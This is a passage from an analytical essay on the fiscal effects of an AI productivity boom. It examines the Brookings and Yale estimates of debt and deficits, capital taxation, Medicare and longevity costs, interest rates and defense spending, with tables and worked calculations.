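The rate on new investment comes from CBO and applies to projects that earn just enough to cover the cost of funding them. The 28 percent combines the corporate tax with a capital gains rate of 9 percent. Dynan and colleagues set that 9 percent at a third of the top fifth's average rate to roughly account for delayed sales and inheritance.

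Each dollar of extra income taxed at 15 percent brings in 42 percent less revenue than a dollar taxed at 25.9 percent, the rate on the top fifth's usual mix of wages and capital income. The table shows the size of the effect.

| Extra TFP growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Fall in 2056 debt (points of GDP) | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | 39 | 136 |
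| 0.5 points | Top fifth, as wages and capital income | 49 | 126 |
| 1 point | Top fifth, as capital income only | 49 | 126 |
| 1 point | Top fifth, as wages and capital income | 94 | 81 |

Doubling the boost to growth does not reduce debt any further if all the gains go to capital. If high earners received part of the gain as wages, the debt ratio would end up below today's level.

A rough calculation comes close to the 45-point gap in the table. In the thirtieth year, the additional income makes up about 26 percent of GDP, and taxing it at 15 percent instead of 25.9 percent costs the government 2.8 percent of GDP. The annual loss starts near zero and grows steadily, so over three decades it adds up to a little over 40 percent of GDP.

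However, the 42 percent figure depends heavily on judgment. Without the allowance for evasion, the tax rate on capital is 19 percent, only 27 percent below the top fifth's rate. The comparison also assumes the alternative is more income for the rich. A 15 percent rate brings in 27 percent less than the 20.6 percent average for all households. On the other hand, AI investment goes largely into computer chips, which count as equipment, so the rate on new AI projects could be closer to 6 percent than 10.

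The loss would also be much smaller within the Brookings paper's ten-year window. In this scenario, GDP is about 9 percent larger after a decade, or about $4.2 trillion based on CBO's projection for 2036. Taxing that income at 15 percent would raise about $460 billion a year less than taxing it at the top fifth's rate, or $235 billion less than taxing it at the average rate for all households. Bove gives no dollar figure for this offset, but either amount would be a substantial part of a $2.2 trillion gain.

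### Yale's estimate for 2030

In July, the Yale Budget Lab examined the same problem over a shorter period. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) reproduces the main findings of the lab's economists, John Iselin and Ryan Nunn. If AI produces rapid growth, federal revenue in 2030 could be up to $216 billion higher than in CBO's baseline, a gain of 3.3 percent. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income.

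Axios reports that GDP grows 3.3 percent a year in this scenario. CBO's baseline is 1.8 percent, so GDP would be about 6 percent larger after four years, and revenue would normally rise by about as much. Iselin and Nunn's revenue increase of 3.3 percent is a little over half of that, so their figures are consistent. The shift from labor to capital reduces revenue proportionally more in their analysis than in Dynan and colleagues', perhaps because they apply the lower labor share to all income, not just to the additional income from AI.

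The optimistic $216 billion is only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO projects for 2030. The lab finds little change in revenue by then if AI speeds up growth only slightly. Iselin and Nunn also note that revenue would rise and fall with inequality among workers, which agrees with Dynan and colleagues' result.

### Taxing capital more

This offset is partly a policy choice, because AI might move income to capital, but Congress decides how heavily to tax that income. Iselin told Axios that the government would be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table" if it did not substantially change how it taxes capital income. To get the full 94-point reduction in debt, Congress would have to raise the effective tax rate on AI's capital income from 15 to 25.9 percent.

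The government could do much of this with existing taxes. Dynan and colleagues cite Zachary Liscow, who argues that current taxes reach about 60 percent of the economic income of the richest 0.1 percent, which includes gains on unsold assets. Liscow would raise the top income tax rate and the corporate rate, and end the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains from before they inherited. A federal wealth tax would reach more of that income, but the courts might find it unconstitutional.

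Higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and investment, and so reduce the growth that was supposed to help the budget. The damage depends on which income Congress taxes. A company that expects just enough profit to justify a new data center may cancel it if taxes rise, while a company making very large profits from an existing AI model has less reason to change its plans. Dynan and colleagues assume that half of AI's capital income comes from existing assets and unusually high profits, so Congress could collect more from that half with less harm to investment.

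Tax avoidance is harder to prevent. Companies can move patents and reported profits to countries with lower taxes, which is especially easy for digital businesses. Owners of capital can also invest abroad unless governments coordinate their tax rates. In an article for Brookings, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood describe a more extreme possibility, in which AI companies that largely run themselves reinvest most of their surplus in data centers and power plants and so report little taxable profit. A tax on consumption, which Korinek and Lockwood favor when labor's share of income becomes very small, would also raise little money until the owners spent their gains.

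The government could instead own part of these businesses. Companies try to minimize their taxes to pay their shareholders more, so a government that held shares would benefit from those efforts. Congress would also find it harder to give up the shares than to cut a tax rate. But if the government borrowed to buy the shares, the debt would rise at first, and taxpayers would bear the losses if the shares fell in value.

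The political objection is that Congress has recently moved in the other direction, with large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025. Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting until most income goes to capital could rule out some options, because the owners of capital would have gained political influence along with their wealth. Not all owners oppose higher taxes. The investor Vinod Khosla has suggested ending the lower rate on capital gains, and Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, has argued that it is in billionaires' interest to support sensible progressive taxation before others design a bad version.

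Congress could recover much of the lost revenue, but only by raising taxes. Musk offers AI as an alternative to decisions he thinks Washington won't make, and a tax increase would be one of them.

### The labor share in 2026

Workers' share of income fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest in the official series, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a broader measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy, which was 49.6 percent in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

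But the decline is much older than generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows labor's share of nonfarm business income falling from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. The share had been mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so AI could account for only a small, most recent part of the decline. *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) attributes the long decline to workers' weaker bargaining power, earlier technology and globalization. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) also dates the record low to before the AI boom.

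The latest figures show workers receiving less than a proportional share of those gains. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent while labor costs per unit of output fell by 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Hourly pay and benefits therefore rose by about 2.9 percent. Unless companies' prices fell as fast as their unit labor costs, the labor share fell again. An AI boom could produce these figures, but so could an ordinary quarter in which companies produced more without hiring many people.

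The cost to the budget so far is modest. If labor receives 60 percent of income, the average federal tax rate is 20.6 percent, and capital income is taxed at 15 percent, then labor income is taxed at about 24 percent. Moving 1 percent of national income from wages to capital would then cost the government about $30 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of GDP.

### Whether displaced workers find new jobs

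There is less evidence that AI has reduced employment. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has so far had small and somewhat mixed effects on the labor market. They find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still to come. Elmendorf told The Center Square that it is hard to identify which job losses AI has caused, so a larger effect could take time to show up in the statistics.

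The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, expects no lasting damage to the tax base because most displaced workers will move into new occupations, as they did after earlier technological changes. It therefore argues that Congress should leave the tax base alone. In its model, with the rates above and GDP 10 percent larger, the labor share would have to drop from 60 to about 40 percent before tax revenue fell. ITIF is right that revenue is unlikely to fall, but the deficit can widen well before that point if revenue grows more slowly than spending.

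Past experience somewhat supports ITIF's optimism about total employment, but offers much less support for its optimism about the workers who lose their jobs. Dynan and colleagues cite research on American communities that lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s. Employment there generally recovered, but almost entirely because new people took jobs. Few of the workers who had lost their jobs found new ones. Ten years after telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, former operators tended to have lower-paying work or none.

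If AI followed this pattern, tax revenue could recover while many displaced workers still needed support. The Brookings paper's participation offset would then come mostly from benefit claims, and its size would depend largely on how much Congress chose to pay in benefits.

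## Longer lives, higher interest rates and defense spending

AI could also add to federal spending even if it disrupted no jobs. If it helps older people live longer, they collect benefits for longer. If it sets off an investment boom, the government may have to pay higher interest on its debt. An arms race would increase the military budget. Bove reports a figure from the Brookings paper for each effect: 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036, about $60 billion more in interest that year, and over $350 billion more in defense spending across the decade.

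These figures are hard to compare because one is a number of people, one is a yearly cost and one is a ten-year total. In 2036 alone, the extra retirees would cost about $200 billion and the defense spending would be perhaps $65 billion. The interest figure is the most doubtful, because most other estimates of AI's effect on interest rates imply a cost several times as large.

### The cost of three million more retirees

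Social Security and Medicare cover people for as long as they live, so a fall in death rates raises spending automatically. CBO expects the two programs to cost $4.7 trillion in 2036, when the country should have a little under 72 million people aged 65 and over. That is about $66,000 per older person. Three million more older people would cost about $200 billion, or 0.4 percent of GDP. This is 9 percent of the $2.2 trillion gain from the conventional shock.

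An earlier Brookings simulation gives nearly the same cost per person. *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2025) estimates how AI might change spending on Social Security and Medicare. In one of its scenarios, 1.5 million extra older people add $101 billion to the deficit in 2034, or about $67,000 each.

The true cost could be somewhat higher or lower. Both programs also serve younger people with disabilities, so $66,000 overstates what they spend on each older person. But the people AI saves would probably be older and sicker than the average retiree, and so need more care. Harris, Mehrotra and So also leave out the taxes that those of working age would keep paying.

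Most of the cost of longer lives would come after 2036, the last year the Brookings paper covers. When Harris, Mehrotra and So assume that death rates fall steeply, they project 2.6 million more older people than expected in 2034 and 9.2 million more in 2044. A ten-year budget window therefore greatly understates the eventual cost.

### How fast death rates would have to fall

The Social Security Administration expects the death rate at each age to fall by 0.74 percent a year. Harris, Mehrotra and So raise this to 2 or 3 percent. Their 3 percent case comes closest to the 3 million extra retirees in the newer paper, so Harris and Mehrotra probably made a similar assumption there. If death rates fell by 3 percent a year, after ten years they would be about 21 percent lower than the Social Security Administration expects.

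That would be a remarkable change, since death rates fall by only 1.24 percent a year even in the program trustees' alternative projection. At that pace, the country would have well under a million extra retirees in 2036, costing about $45 billion.

Harris, Mehrotra and So defend their assumption by pointing to Japan, where death rates fell by about 6 percent a year from 1948 to 1958. But Japan was recovering from a war, and according to the research they cite, the decline came from more protein in people's diets, regular health checks in schools, new health laws and farm reforms. The United States already has most of these things, so Japan's experience shows that death rates can fall this fast, but not that AI could cause such a decline in a rich country.

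Most of the clinical evidence on AI concerns diagnosis rather than survival. In a test on more than 300 difficult cases, Google's diagnostic system AMIE included the correct diagnosis among its ten best guesses 59 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for human clinicians. In another study, AI cut the wait for a radiologist to read a chest X-ray from about 11 days to 3.

The strongest evidence Bove cites on deaths is for an algorithm that identifies hospital patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Mortality was 17 percent lower with the algorithm. This is an association, so other improvements in care could explain part of the difference, and the finding covers only one condition among hospital patients.

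Better diagnosis alone probably couldn't produce the fall in death rates that Harris and Mehrotra seem to assume. Harris, Mehrotra and So cite an estimate that diagnostic errors lead to 371,000 deaths a year in the United States. About 3 million Americans die each year, so preventing all the deaths from diagnostic errors would lower the total by about 12 percent, and some of the people saved would soon die of something else.

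The rest would have to come from better prevention or new treatments. AI already helps with early drug research. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has made high-confidence predictions for more than three times as much of the body's protein as decades of experiments had covered. But new drugs usually take ten years or more to reach patients, so AI would have to shorten testing as well as discovery to save many lives by 2036.

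AI has improved a lot since most of these studies, and a 3 percent annual fall may be possible. For now, the 3 million extra retirees are best seen as the result of a medical success that nobody has yet seen, and most people would gladly pay what it would cost.

### What decides whether AI makes Medicare cheaper

Harris, Mehrotra and So model the health side of the budget as a simple product:

```
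Medicare spending = older population
                  × care used per person
                  × price of care
                  × share of the cost that Medicare pays
```

AI can change the first three terms. If AI lowers death rates, the older population grows, which also raises Social Security spending. Better health could reduce the care each person uses, but more effective treatments could lead people to seek more. Prices could fall if AI makes hospitals and clinics more efficient.

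In the simulations, Harris, Mehrotra and So change the growth rates of these terms, phase in the changes over four years and add the resulting interest costs. They hold economy-wide productivity and tax revenue at their expected levels. The last two columns of the table show how much larger or smaller the deficit would be than in their baseline.

| Scenario | Yearly fall in death rates | Change in yearly growth of care used per person | Change in yearly growth of prices | Deficit in 2036 | Deficit in 2044 (% of GDP) |
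|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lives only | 2% | none | none | +$155 billion | +0.9 |
| Modest improvement in care | 2% | −0.5 points | −0.5 points | −$114 billion | −0.3 |
| Major improvement, less care used | 3% | −1 point | −1 point | −$251 billion | −0.8 |
| Major improvement, more care used | 3% | +1 point | −1 point | +$269 billion | +1.6 |

(The written description of the modest scenario has use and prices growing slightly faster, but the parameters and results have both growing more slowly.)

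The two scenarios with major improvements differ only in how much care people use. The deficit rises by 1.63 percent of GDP by 2044 if people use more care and falls by 0.82 percent if they use less. When people use more care, the extra use cancels out the lower prices, so Medicare spends about as much per person as it would have without AI. Nearly all of the increase in the deficit then comes from people living longer.

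So AI improves this part of the budget only if growth in Medicare spending per person slows enough to offset the cost of covering the additional people. Based on interpolation between the two scenarios, spending per person would have to grow roughly 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than expected for the savings to equal that cost in 2044.

The Affordable Care Act, a major 2010 health insurance law designed partly to lower costs, shows how hard that would be. Medicare's prices rose by 14.2 percent from 2010 to 2018. According to research that Harris, Mehrotra and So cite, they would have risen by 19.4 percent without the law, a difference of about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year. AI would have to slow the growth of spending per person by about twice as much, and for twenty years instead of eight.

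The first version of the study, *The Fiscal Frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024), had a more favorable range. It also allowed AI to raise productivity across the economy, and its estimates ranged from an increase in the 2044 deficit of 1 percent of GDP to a decrease of 1.5 percent. If removing the productivity gains was the main revision, it moved each end of the range by only 0.6 or 0.7 percent of GDP.

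In the July 2026 paper, by contrast, a productivity boom reduces the deficit by almost 5 percent of GDP in half the time. Two of the three economists worked on both papers, so the results probably differ because the July paper assumes a much larger boom, rather than because it takes a different view of how the budget works.

### Whether AI would cut waste in health care

Administration accounts for a quarter of health spending. In 2023, the health researcher Nikhil Sahni and colleagues estimated that AI could cut health spending by $360 billion within five years, with more than a third of the savings coming from administration.

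Some individual AI tools do seem to save money:

- An automated test for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, cost 23 percent less than standard screening and worked just as well. Another study found that AI screening saved money only if more than 23 percent of diabetic patients came for their yearly test.
- In a simulation of colonoscopies, AI assistance prevented about 7,200 cases of cancer and 2,100 deaths, and saved $290 million a year. Medicare will cost about $1.06 trillion in 2026, so savings of this size would amount to less than 0.03 percent of its budget, even if Medicare received all of them.

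New medical technology has more often raised total spending. A review cited by Harris, Mehrotra and So found that technology accounts for 35 percent of the growth in health costs, on average across studies. A new method may cost less per patient, but it lets doctors treat diseases they previously couldn't, and better tests find more people to treat. Some of those people never needed treatment. One study estimated that over thirty years, doctors diagnosed 1.3 million American women with breast tumors that would never have caused symptoms.

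Riedl adds that better medicine delays the cost of serious illness and end-of-life care but doesn't prevent it. A patient who survives a heart attack at 75 may need years of treatment for dementia at 90. The cost of that later care can cancel out the savings from avoiding an earlier illness.

Harris, Mehrotra and So think AI could be different because patients can use it without a doctor. A phone app can already detect anemia from a photograph of someone's fingernails. They cite a program of personalized preventive care as a guide to what AI coaching might achieve. After three years, 14.6 percent of its members had visited an emergency room, compared with 17.3 percent of similar patients outside it. But human doctors ran that program, and its members may have been unusually careful about their health.

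The opposite could happen if hospitals adopt AI more slowly than other businesses. The Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) assumes they do, and in its model faster growth makes the deficit worse. If productivity elsewhere grows by 2.7 percent a year instead of 1.8 percent, health prices outpace other prices by 1.8 percent a year instead of 1.1 percent. By 2035, the country spends 21.7 percent of GDP on health care instead of 21 percent. The government pays for about half of this care, so it would spend roughly an extra 0.35 percent of GDP.

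More efficient hospitals would help the budget only if they passed the savings on to Medicare, which Riedl doubts they will do. Saving $251 billion, as in the most favorable scenario, is possible but would require doctors, patients and Congress all to behave differently than they have in the past.

### Why AI could raise the neutral interest rate

The neutral rate is the interest rate, after inflation, at which the economy neither overheats nor slackens. At that rate, households want to save as much as businesses and governments want to borrow. Economists can't observe it directly, so they estimate it with models.

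AI could raise the neutral rate in two ways. Companies that expect AI to be very profitable will borrow more to build data centers and power plants, even at higher rates. Households that expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. More borrowing and less saving push up interest rates, including those the Treasury pays.

AI is creating a large demand for investment. Data centers could require 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032, according to Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026). A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years. The columnist describes a growing consensus that this spending will raise the neutral interest rate, though the idea remains controversial.

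In *What Next for r*?* (2025), Lukasz Rachel, an economist at University College London, puts the current neutral rate for safe assets such as government bonds somewhere between 0 and 1.2 percent. Using a model of saving and investment in rich countries, he estimates that an AI boom would add about one percentage point, building up over perhaps five years.

### What $60 billion in extra interest implies

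CBO projects that debt held by the public will be $56.2 trillion in 2036. The Brookings figure of $60 billion is 0.11 percent of that debt, which implies that AI would raise the average interest rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Two other calculations also put the added interest cost in 2036 at about $60 billion for each tenth of a point. In *1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB) uses a CBO tool to estimate that rates 0.1 points above projections would raise interest costs that year from just over $2.14 trillion to about $2.2 trillion. Riedl calculates that a 0.4-point rise, the middle of a range based on studies by the International Monetary Fund and the accounting firm Ernst & Young, would cost $240 billion in 2036.

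A tenth of a point is far below the other estimates:

| Estimate | Rise in interest rates (percentage points) | Extra interest in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings paper | about 0.1 (implied) | $60 billion |
| Riedl | 0.4 | $240 billion |
| Washington Examiner | 0.5 | about $300 billion |
| Rachel | 1.0 | about $550 billion |

The last two costs come from applying CRFB's figures to the rate increases, assuming the higher rates last for most of the decade.

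Dynan and colleagues report that when CBO models faster TFP growth, it raises its interest rate projections by roughly the same amount. Under that assumption, a boom like that of the late 1990s, when TFP growth rose by about 0.6 percentage points, would add around $350 billion to interest costs in 2036, almost six times the Brookings figure. A boom big enough to produce the whole $2.2 trillion gain might add much more.

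One way to reconcile the Brookings figure with the others is to treat the $60 billion as an additional amount specific to AI. Harris and colleagues list higher interest rates among both the conventional effects of a productivity boom and the five offsets, so the conventional shock may already include most of the rate increase.

The $60 billion could also be a net figure. A boom that reduced borrowing might save the government about $350 billion in interest in 2036. If total interest costs still rose by $60 billion, higher rates must have added about $410 billion. That would take a rate increase of about 0.7 percentage points, which is well within the range of the other estimates.

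If neither explanation is right, the Brookings paper is much too optimistic about interest rates. Replacing its tenth of a percentage point with Rachel's full point would raise this offset from about 3 percent of the $2.2 trillion gain to about 25 percent.

### What could hold interest rates down

In *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?*, the bond investment company PIMCO disputes the usual argument that rates will rise, saying that existing evidence offers little support for it.

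Some of AI's other effects would also push rates down. Rachel finds that people save more for retirement when they expect to live longer, which helps explain why the neutral rate fell for decades. If AI adds millions of retirees, as in the Brookings scenario, it should increase saving. Greater inequality could do the same, because rich households save a larger share of their income. Rachel cites research suggesting that rising inequality may have lowered the neutral rate by about one percentage point over thirty years.

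The offsets in the Brookings paper partly counteract each other. Longer lives and a shift of income toward owners of capital would cost the government money directly, but they could also lower its borrowing costs. Adding up separate estimates of each offset would therefore overstate their combined effect.

Dynan and colleagues suggest that faster American growth could also hold interest rates down by attracting foreign investors, whose money would help pay for the data centers. But they note that continuing investment in computers and energy could push rates up further than CBO assumes.

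Foreign money would help most if the boom were mainly American. If Europe and Asia were also building data centers, their companies would compete for the same savings. A worldwide boom would probably raise rates everywhere.

If interest rates didn't rise, debt in Dynan and colleagues' first scenario would be about 124 percent of GDP after thirty years instead of 136 percent. Higher rates therefore cancel nearly a quarter of the improvement that growth would otherwise bring. Riedl finds a similar share for 2036.

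Higher interest rates threaten the debt ratio less than the deficit, because the ratio depends on the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. If AI raises both by one percentage point, the existing debt grows no faster relative to the economy. Silicon Continent's *r without g*, an article on the risk to Europe, makes this argument but adds that a country has to share in the boom. In connected financial markets, a country with little AI growth would still pay the higher rates. The article cites an estimate that AI would raise interest rates by 1.18 percentage points if it restored all the productivity growth lost since 1950.

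The United States could face a temporary version of this problem. Companies are borrowing now to build data centers, but productivity gains may take years to appear. CRFB estimates that if interest rates were one percentage point higher throughout the decade and nothing else changed, debt would reach almost 128 percent of GDP in 2036 instead of 120 percent. If the AI boom disappointed investors, the government could be left with some of that extra debt and little extra growth, though rates would probably fall once the investment stopped.

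### The arms race

The Brookings paper counts higher defense spending as an offset to AI's budget gains. In its scenario, American companies develop AI with military uses, rival countries spend more to keep up, and the United States then spends more to stay ahead. Harris and colleagues estimate the cost at more than $350 billion over ten years.

That is an average of $35 billion a year. If the spending started small and grew steadily, it would reach about $65 billion in 2036, or 0.14 percent of GDP. CBO projects a defense budget of $1.1 trillion that year, which the additional spending would increase by about 6 percent.

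An arms race that adds $65 billion to defense spending is very mild. In CBO's baseline, defense spending falls from 2.8 percent of GDP in 2026 to 2.4 percent in 2036. With that addition, it would still fall to 2.5 percent. Defense spending averaged 4.1 percent of GDP from 1976 to 2025, a period that includes the last part of the Cold War. Returning to that average would cost almost $800 billion more in 2036 than CBO projects.

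Keeping defense at its current share of GDP, as Congress might do out of habit, could also cost more than the assumed arms race. If AI makes GDP 10 percent larger by 2036 and defense stays at 2.8 percent of GDP, the military would receive about $340 billion more that year than CBO expects. That is nearly as much as the Brookings offset for the whole decade.

AI is still a small part of military spending. Riedl notes that it accounted for less than 1 percent of the Defense Department's 2024 budget request, which would be under $9 billion. AI might make logistics and intelligence work cheaper, but Riedl points out that the military has usually spent such savings on new capabilities. AI is therefore more likely to increase military spending than to reduce it.

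However, the additional defense spending doesn't follow from economic growth the way the other costs do. Retirees receive benefits under existing law, and lenders set interest rates without Congress's approval. But Congress can refuse to spend more on defense, move money from older weapons to AI, or raise taxes to pay for the increase. Rachel similarly treats rearmament and AI as separate influences on interest rates.

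An arms race could also happen without a productivity boom. AI that is good at finding targets or breaking into computer networks could alarm rival governments even if it did little for ordinary businesses. The United States would then face the extra defense costs without the added tax revenue from a boom to help pay for them. Alternatively, AI could greatly enlarge the economy while the major powers agreed to limit its military use.

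The defense offset is therefore best treated as a political risk that AI makes more likely. A forecast of future deficits can reasonably include it, but, like a tax cut, it is weak evidence against the claim that AI could generate enough money to fix the budget.

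## What remains after the offsets, and whether much faster growth changes the answer

Even if the offsets cancel more than half of the gain from an AI boom, the 2036 deficit would be well below CBO's projection. The debt ratio would probably stop rising during the boom, then rise slowly once growth returned to normal. Growth as fast as Musk expects could do much more, but only if interest rates rose less than growth did, or if Congress saved much of the new revenue.

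### The deficit in 2036

Harris and colleagues put the combined offsets at more than half of the gain from the conventional shock. Pringle reports a range of half to two-thirds. The offsets would therefore reduce the $2.2 trillion gain by $1.1 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, leaving the government with between $700 billion and $1.1 trillion.

CBO projects a deficit of $3.1 trillion for 2036. Subtracting the remaining gain leaves a deficit of $2.0 trillion to $2.4 trillion, or 4.3 to 5.1 percent of the GDP in CBO's baseline. The boom would also raise GDP. If GDP were 10 percent larger, the deficit would be 3.9 to 4.7 percent of GDP.

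The government would borrow at least as many dollars in 2036 as in fiscal 2026, when the deficit was $1.99 trillion. But the economy would be about 60 percent larger, partly because of inflation, so it could carry that borrowing more easily.

The conventional shock would cut the 2036 deficit by about 70 percent before the offsets and by roughly a quarter to a third after them. By comparison, Bove reports that the deficit fell by roughly 60 percent between 1992 and 2002, a period that includes the boom of the 1990s.

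### How much of the offset comes from wages and work

The costs of longer lives, defense and interest make up less than a third of the total. The table combines the published figures with the estimates already made for retirees and for defense in 2036, and its last row shows what remains.

| Offset in 2036 | If offsets take half | If offsets take two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million more retirees | $200 billion | $200 billion |
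| Defense | $65 billion | $65 billion |
| Interest | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Lower-taxed income and displaced workers | $775 billion | $1,140 billion |
| Total | $1,100 billion | $1,465 billion |

So 70 to almost 80 percent of the offset has to come from AI's effect on wages and work. At today's pay, 6 million displaced workers would cost the government between $60 billion and $370 billion a year in lost taxes and added support, depending on how generous Congress was and whether machines replaced the workers' output. The shift of income toward capital would then have to cost at least $400 billion, and possibly more than $1 trillion.

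A boom like that of the 1990s could hardly produce the higher figure. If GDP were 10 percent larger and all the extra income went to capital, the government would lose about $260 billion by taxing that income at 15 percent instead of the 20.6 percent average. If GDP were 25 percent larger, the loss would be about $650 billion, which is much closer to the higher figure.

The size of the conventional gain also points to a GDP at least a quarter larger, unless the budget responds to growth much more strongly than CBO expects. Both calculations are indirect, but they suggest that Harris and colleagues may have assumed a boom more than twice as strong as the internet's. If so, Musk can't dismiss their paper as a study of an ordinary boom.

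### Whether the debt ratio would still rise

The debt ratio can stop rising even with a deficit of 4 or 5 percent of GDP, as long as the deficit is no larger than g × d / (1 + g), where g is nominal growth and d is the debt ratio.

The next table applies the formula to the Brookings results. It assumes the boom makes GDP 10 percent larger by 2036, which raises nominal growth from 3.9 to 4.9 percent a year, and that the budget savings build up in equal steps over the decade. These are rough calculations from the published totals, not results from the paper.

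| Case | Deficit in 2036 (% of GDP) | Debt in 2036 (% of GDP) | Deficit that holds the ratio steady if the boom continues | Deficit that holds the ratio steady if growth returns to 3.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline | 6.7 | 120 | no boom | 4.5 |
| Conventional shock | 1.8 | 86 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Offsets take half | 3.9 | 98 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Offsets take two-thirds | 4.7 | 102 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

After the offsets, debt in 2036 would be about the same share of GDP as it is now. While the boom continued, the ratio would fall slightly in the better case and hold steady in the worse one. If growth then returned to normal and the deficit stayed the same share of GDP, the ratio would rise by 0.3 to 0.9 points a year. In CBO's baseline, it rises by more than 2 points a year at that stage.

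If a bigger boom made GDP a quarter larger, debt would be lower, at 86 to 89 percent of GDP in 2036, and falling by more than a percentage point a year. The ratio would still start to rise again slowly once growth returned to normal.

These results support Musk's claim more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Even with every offset included, an AI boom of the assumed size could keep the debt from outgrowing the economy for about a decade, though it would not balance the budget. As in the Yale Budget Lab's best case, which Axios reported, debt can level off while the government still runs a sizable deficit. The result depends on Congress, since a permanent tax cut worth 1 percent of GDP would make the debt-to-GDP ratio rise again in either case with offsets.

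### Musk's reply

Musk could answer that he expects much faster growth than in any past boom. On December 24, 2025, he predicted double-digit US growth within 12 to 18 months and said triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Triple-digit growth would at least double the economy every year. He based the triple-digit forecast on the idea that growth should follow the amount of intelligence a society applies, including machine intelligence.

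The Brookings paper gives this reply some support, since its results depend more on GDP growth than on anything else. Harris and colleagues also built their model on historical evidence, and no large rich country has ever grown by 10 percent a year because of a new technology. The model can show what an unusually strong boom would do, but it is a poor test of a forecast of unprecedented growth.

OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several forecasts similar to Musk's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of 30 percent or more. In a post that Musk endorsed, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for an economy that doubles every year in the 2030s.

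Wolfers (2026), in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*, argues that even the optimists aren't forecasting the growth the government needs. This is true of most economists' forecasts. The Peterson Foundation calculates that even before the 2025 budget law, closing the deficit would have taken growth of 4.31 percent a year, compared with median forecasts of around 2.5 percent. But Amodei and Musk forecast more than enough growth, so the disagreement with them is about whether it will happen.

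The faster growth Musk predicted has not arrived so far. His two deadlines for it are December 24, 2026, and June 2027. Pringle cites a forecast by the bank BNP Paribas of 2.6 percent growth in 2026. Growth would have to rise to about four times that rate within months to meet even the later deadline.

### Anthropic's extreme scenario

The most detailed account of very fast growth is the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026. In it, growth reaches 15.4 percent a year in 2030, when GDP is about 40 percent larger than in mid-2026. The Chinese news service 财联社 puts GDP at that point at $44.4 trillion. In CBO's baseline, GDP reaches a similar figure only around 2035, partly because of inflation.

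The scenario rests on strong assumptions about how people would use AI:

- By 2030, AI affects roughly half of the tasks that managers, professionals, salespeople and office workers did in 2025.
- It more than doubles productivity on those tasks.
- It does 90 percent of this work alone and assists a person with the rest.
- It creates no new tasks for people.

Korinek and colleagues don't present this scenario as a forecast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed it at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in October. Cailian Press reports that he acknowledged such growth would require a continuing stream of new industries and inventions.

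With 2 percent inflation, nominal growth would be almost 18 percent. If debt were equal to GDP, the government could run a deficit of 15 percent of GDP, more than twice the present deficit, without raising the ratio of debt to GDP. At the present deficit, the ratio would fall by about 9 percentage points in a year.

The effect on the deficit would be smaller. Total labor income in the scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and nearly all the extra income, about $11 trillion a year, goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. A 15 percent tax on that extra income would raise roughly $1.6 trillion, or about three-quarters of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO projects for 2030. The Yale Budget Lab's estimate for rapid growth implies that the Treasury would collect only about 10 cents of each extra dollar, or $1.1 trillion in total.

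The government could also face a large bill if it chose to support displaced workers. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in this scenario, putting almost 14 million more people out of work. Supporting them would cost about $75 billion a year at current spending per unemployed worker, or almost $600 billion at current spending per retiree. Korinek and colleagues calculate that fully replacing the income lost by office and professional workers would take 9 percent of GDP, or about $4 trillion. The economy could afford this because the total gain is almost three times these workers' loss, but the government would need to raise far more from those who gain than the present tax system would.

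### Ten years of 6 or 10 percent growth

Whether very fast growth lowers the debt ratio depends mostly on interest rates. The table starts with debt equal to GDP and inflation of 2 percent. Taxes and program spending keep pace with GDP, so the primary deficit stays at 3 percent of GDP. The government initially pays an average of 3.3 percent interest on its debt.

| Real growth for ten years | Interest rate doesn't rise | Rises half as much as growth | Rises as much as growth |
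|---|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 88% | 104% | 124% |
| 10% a year | 65% | 89% | 123% |

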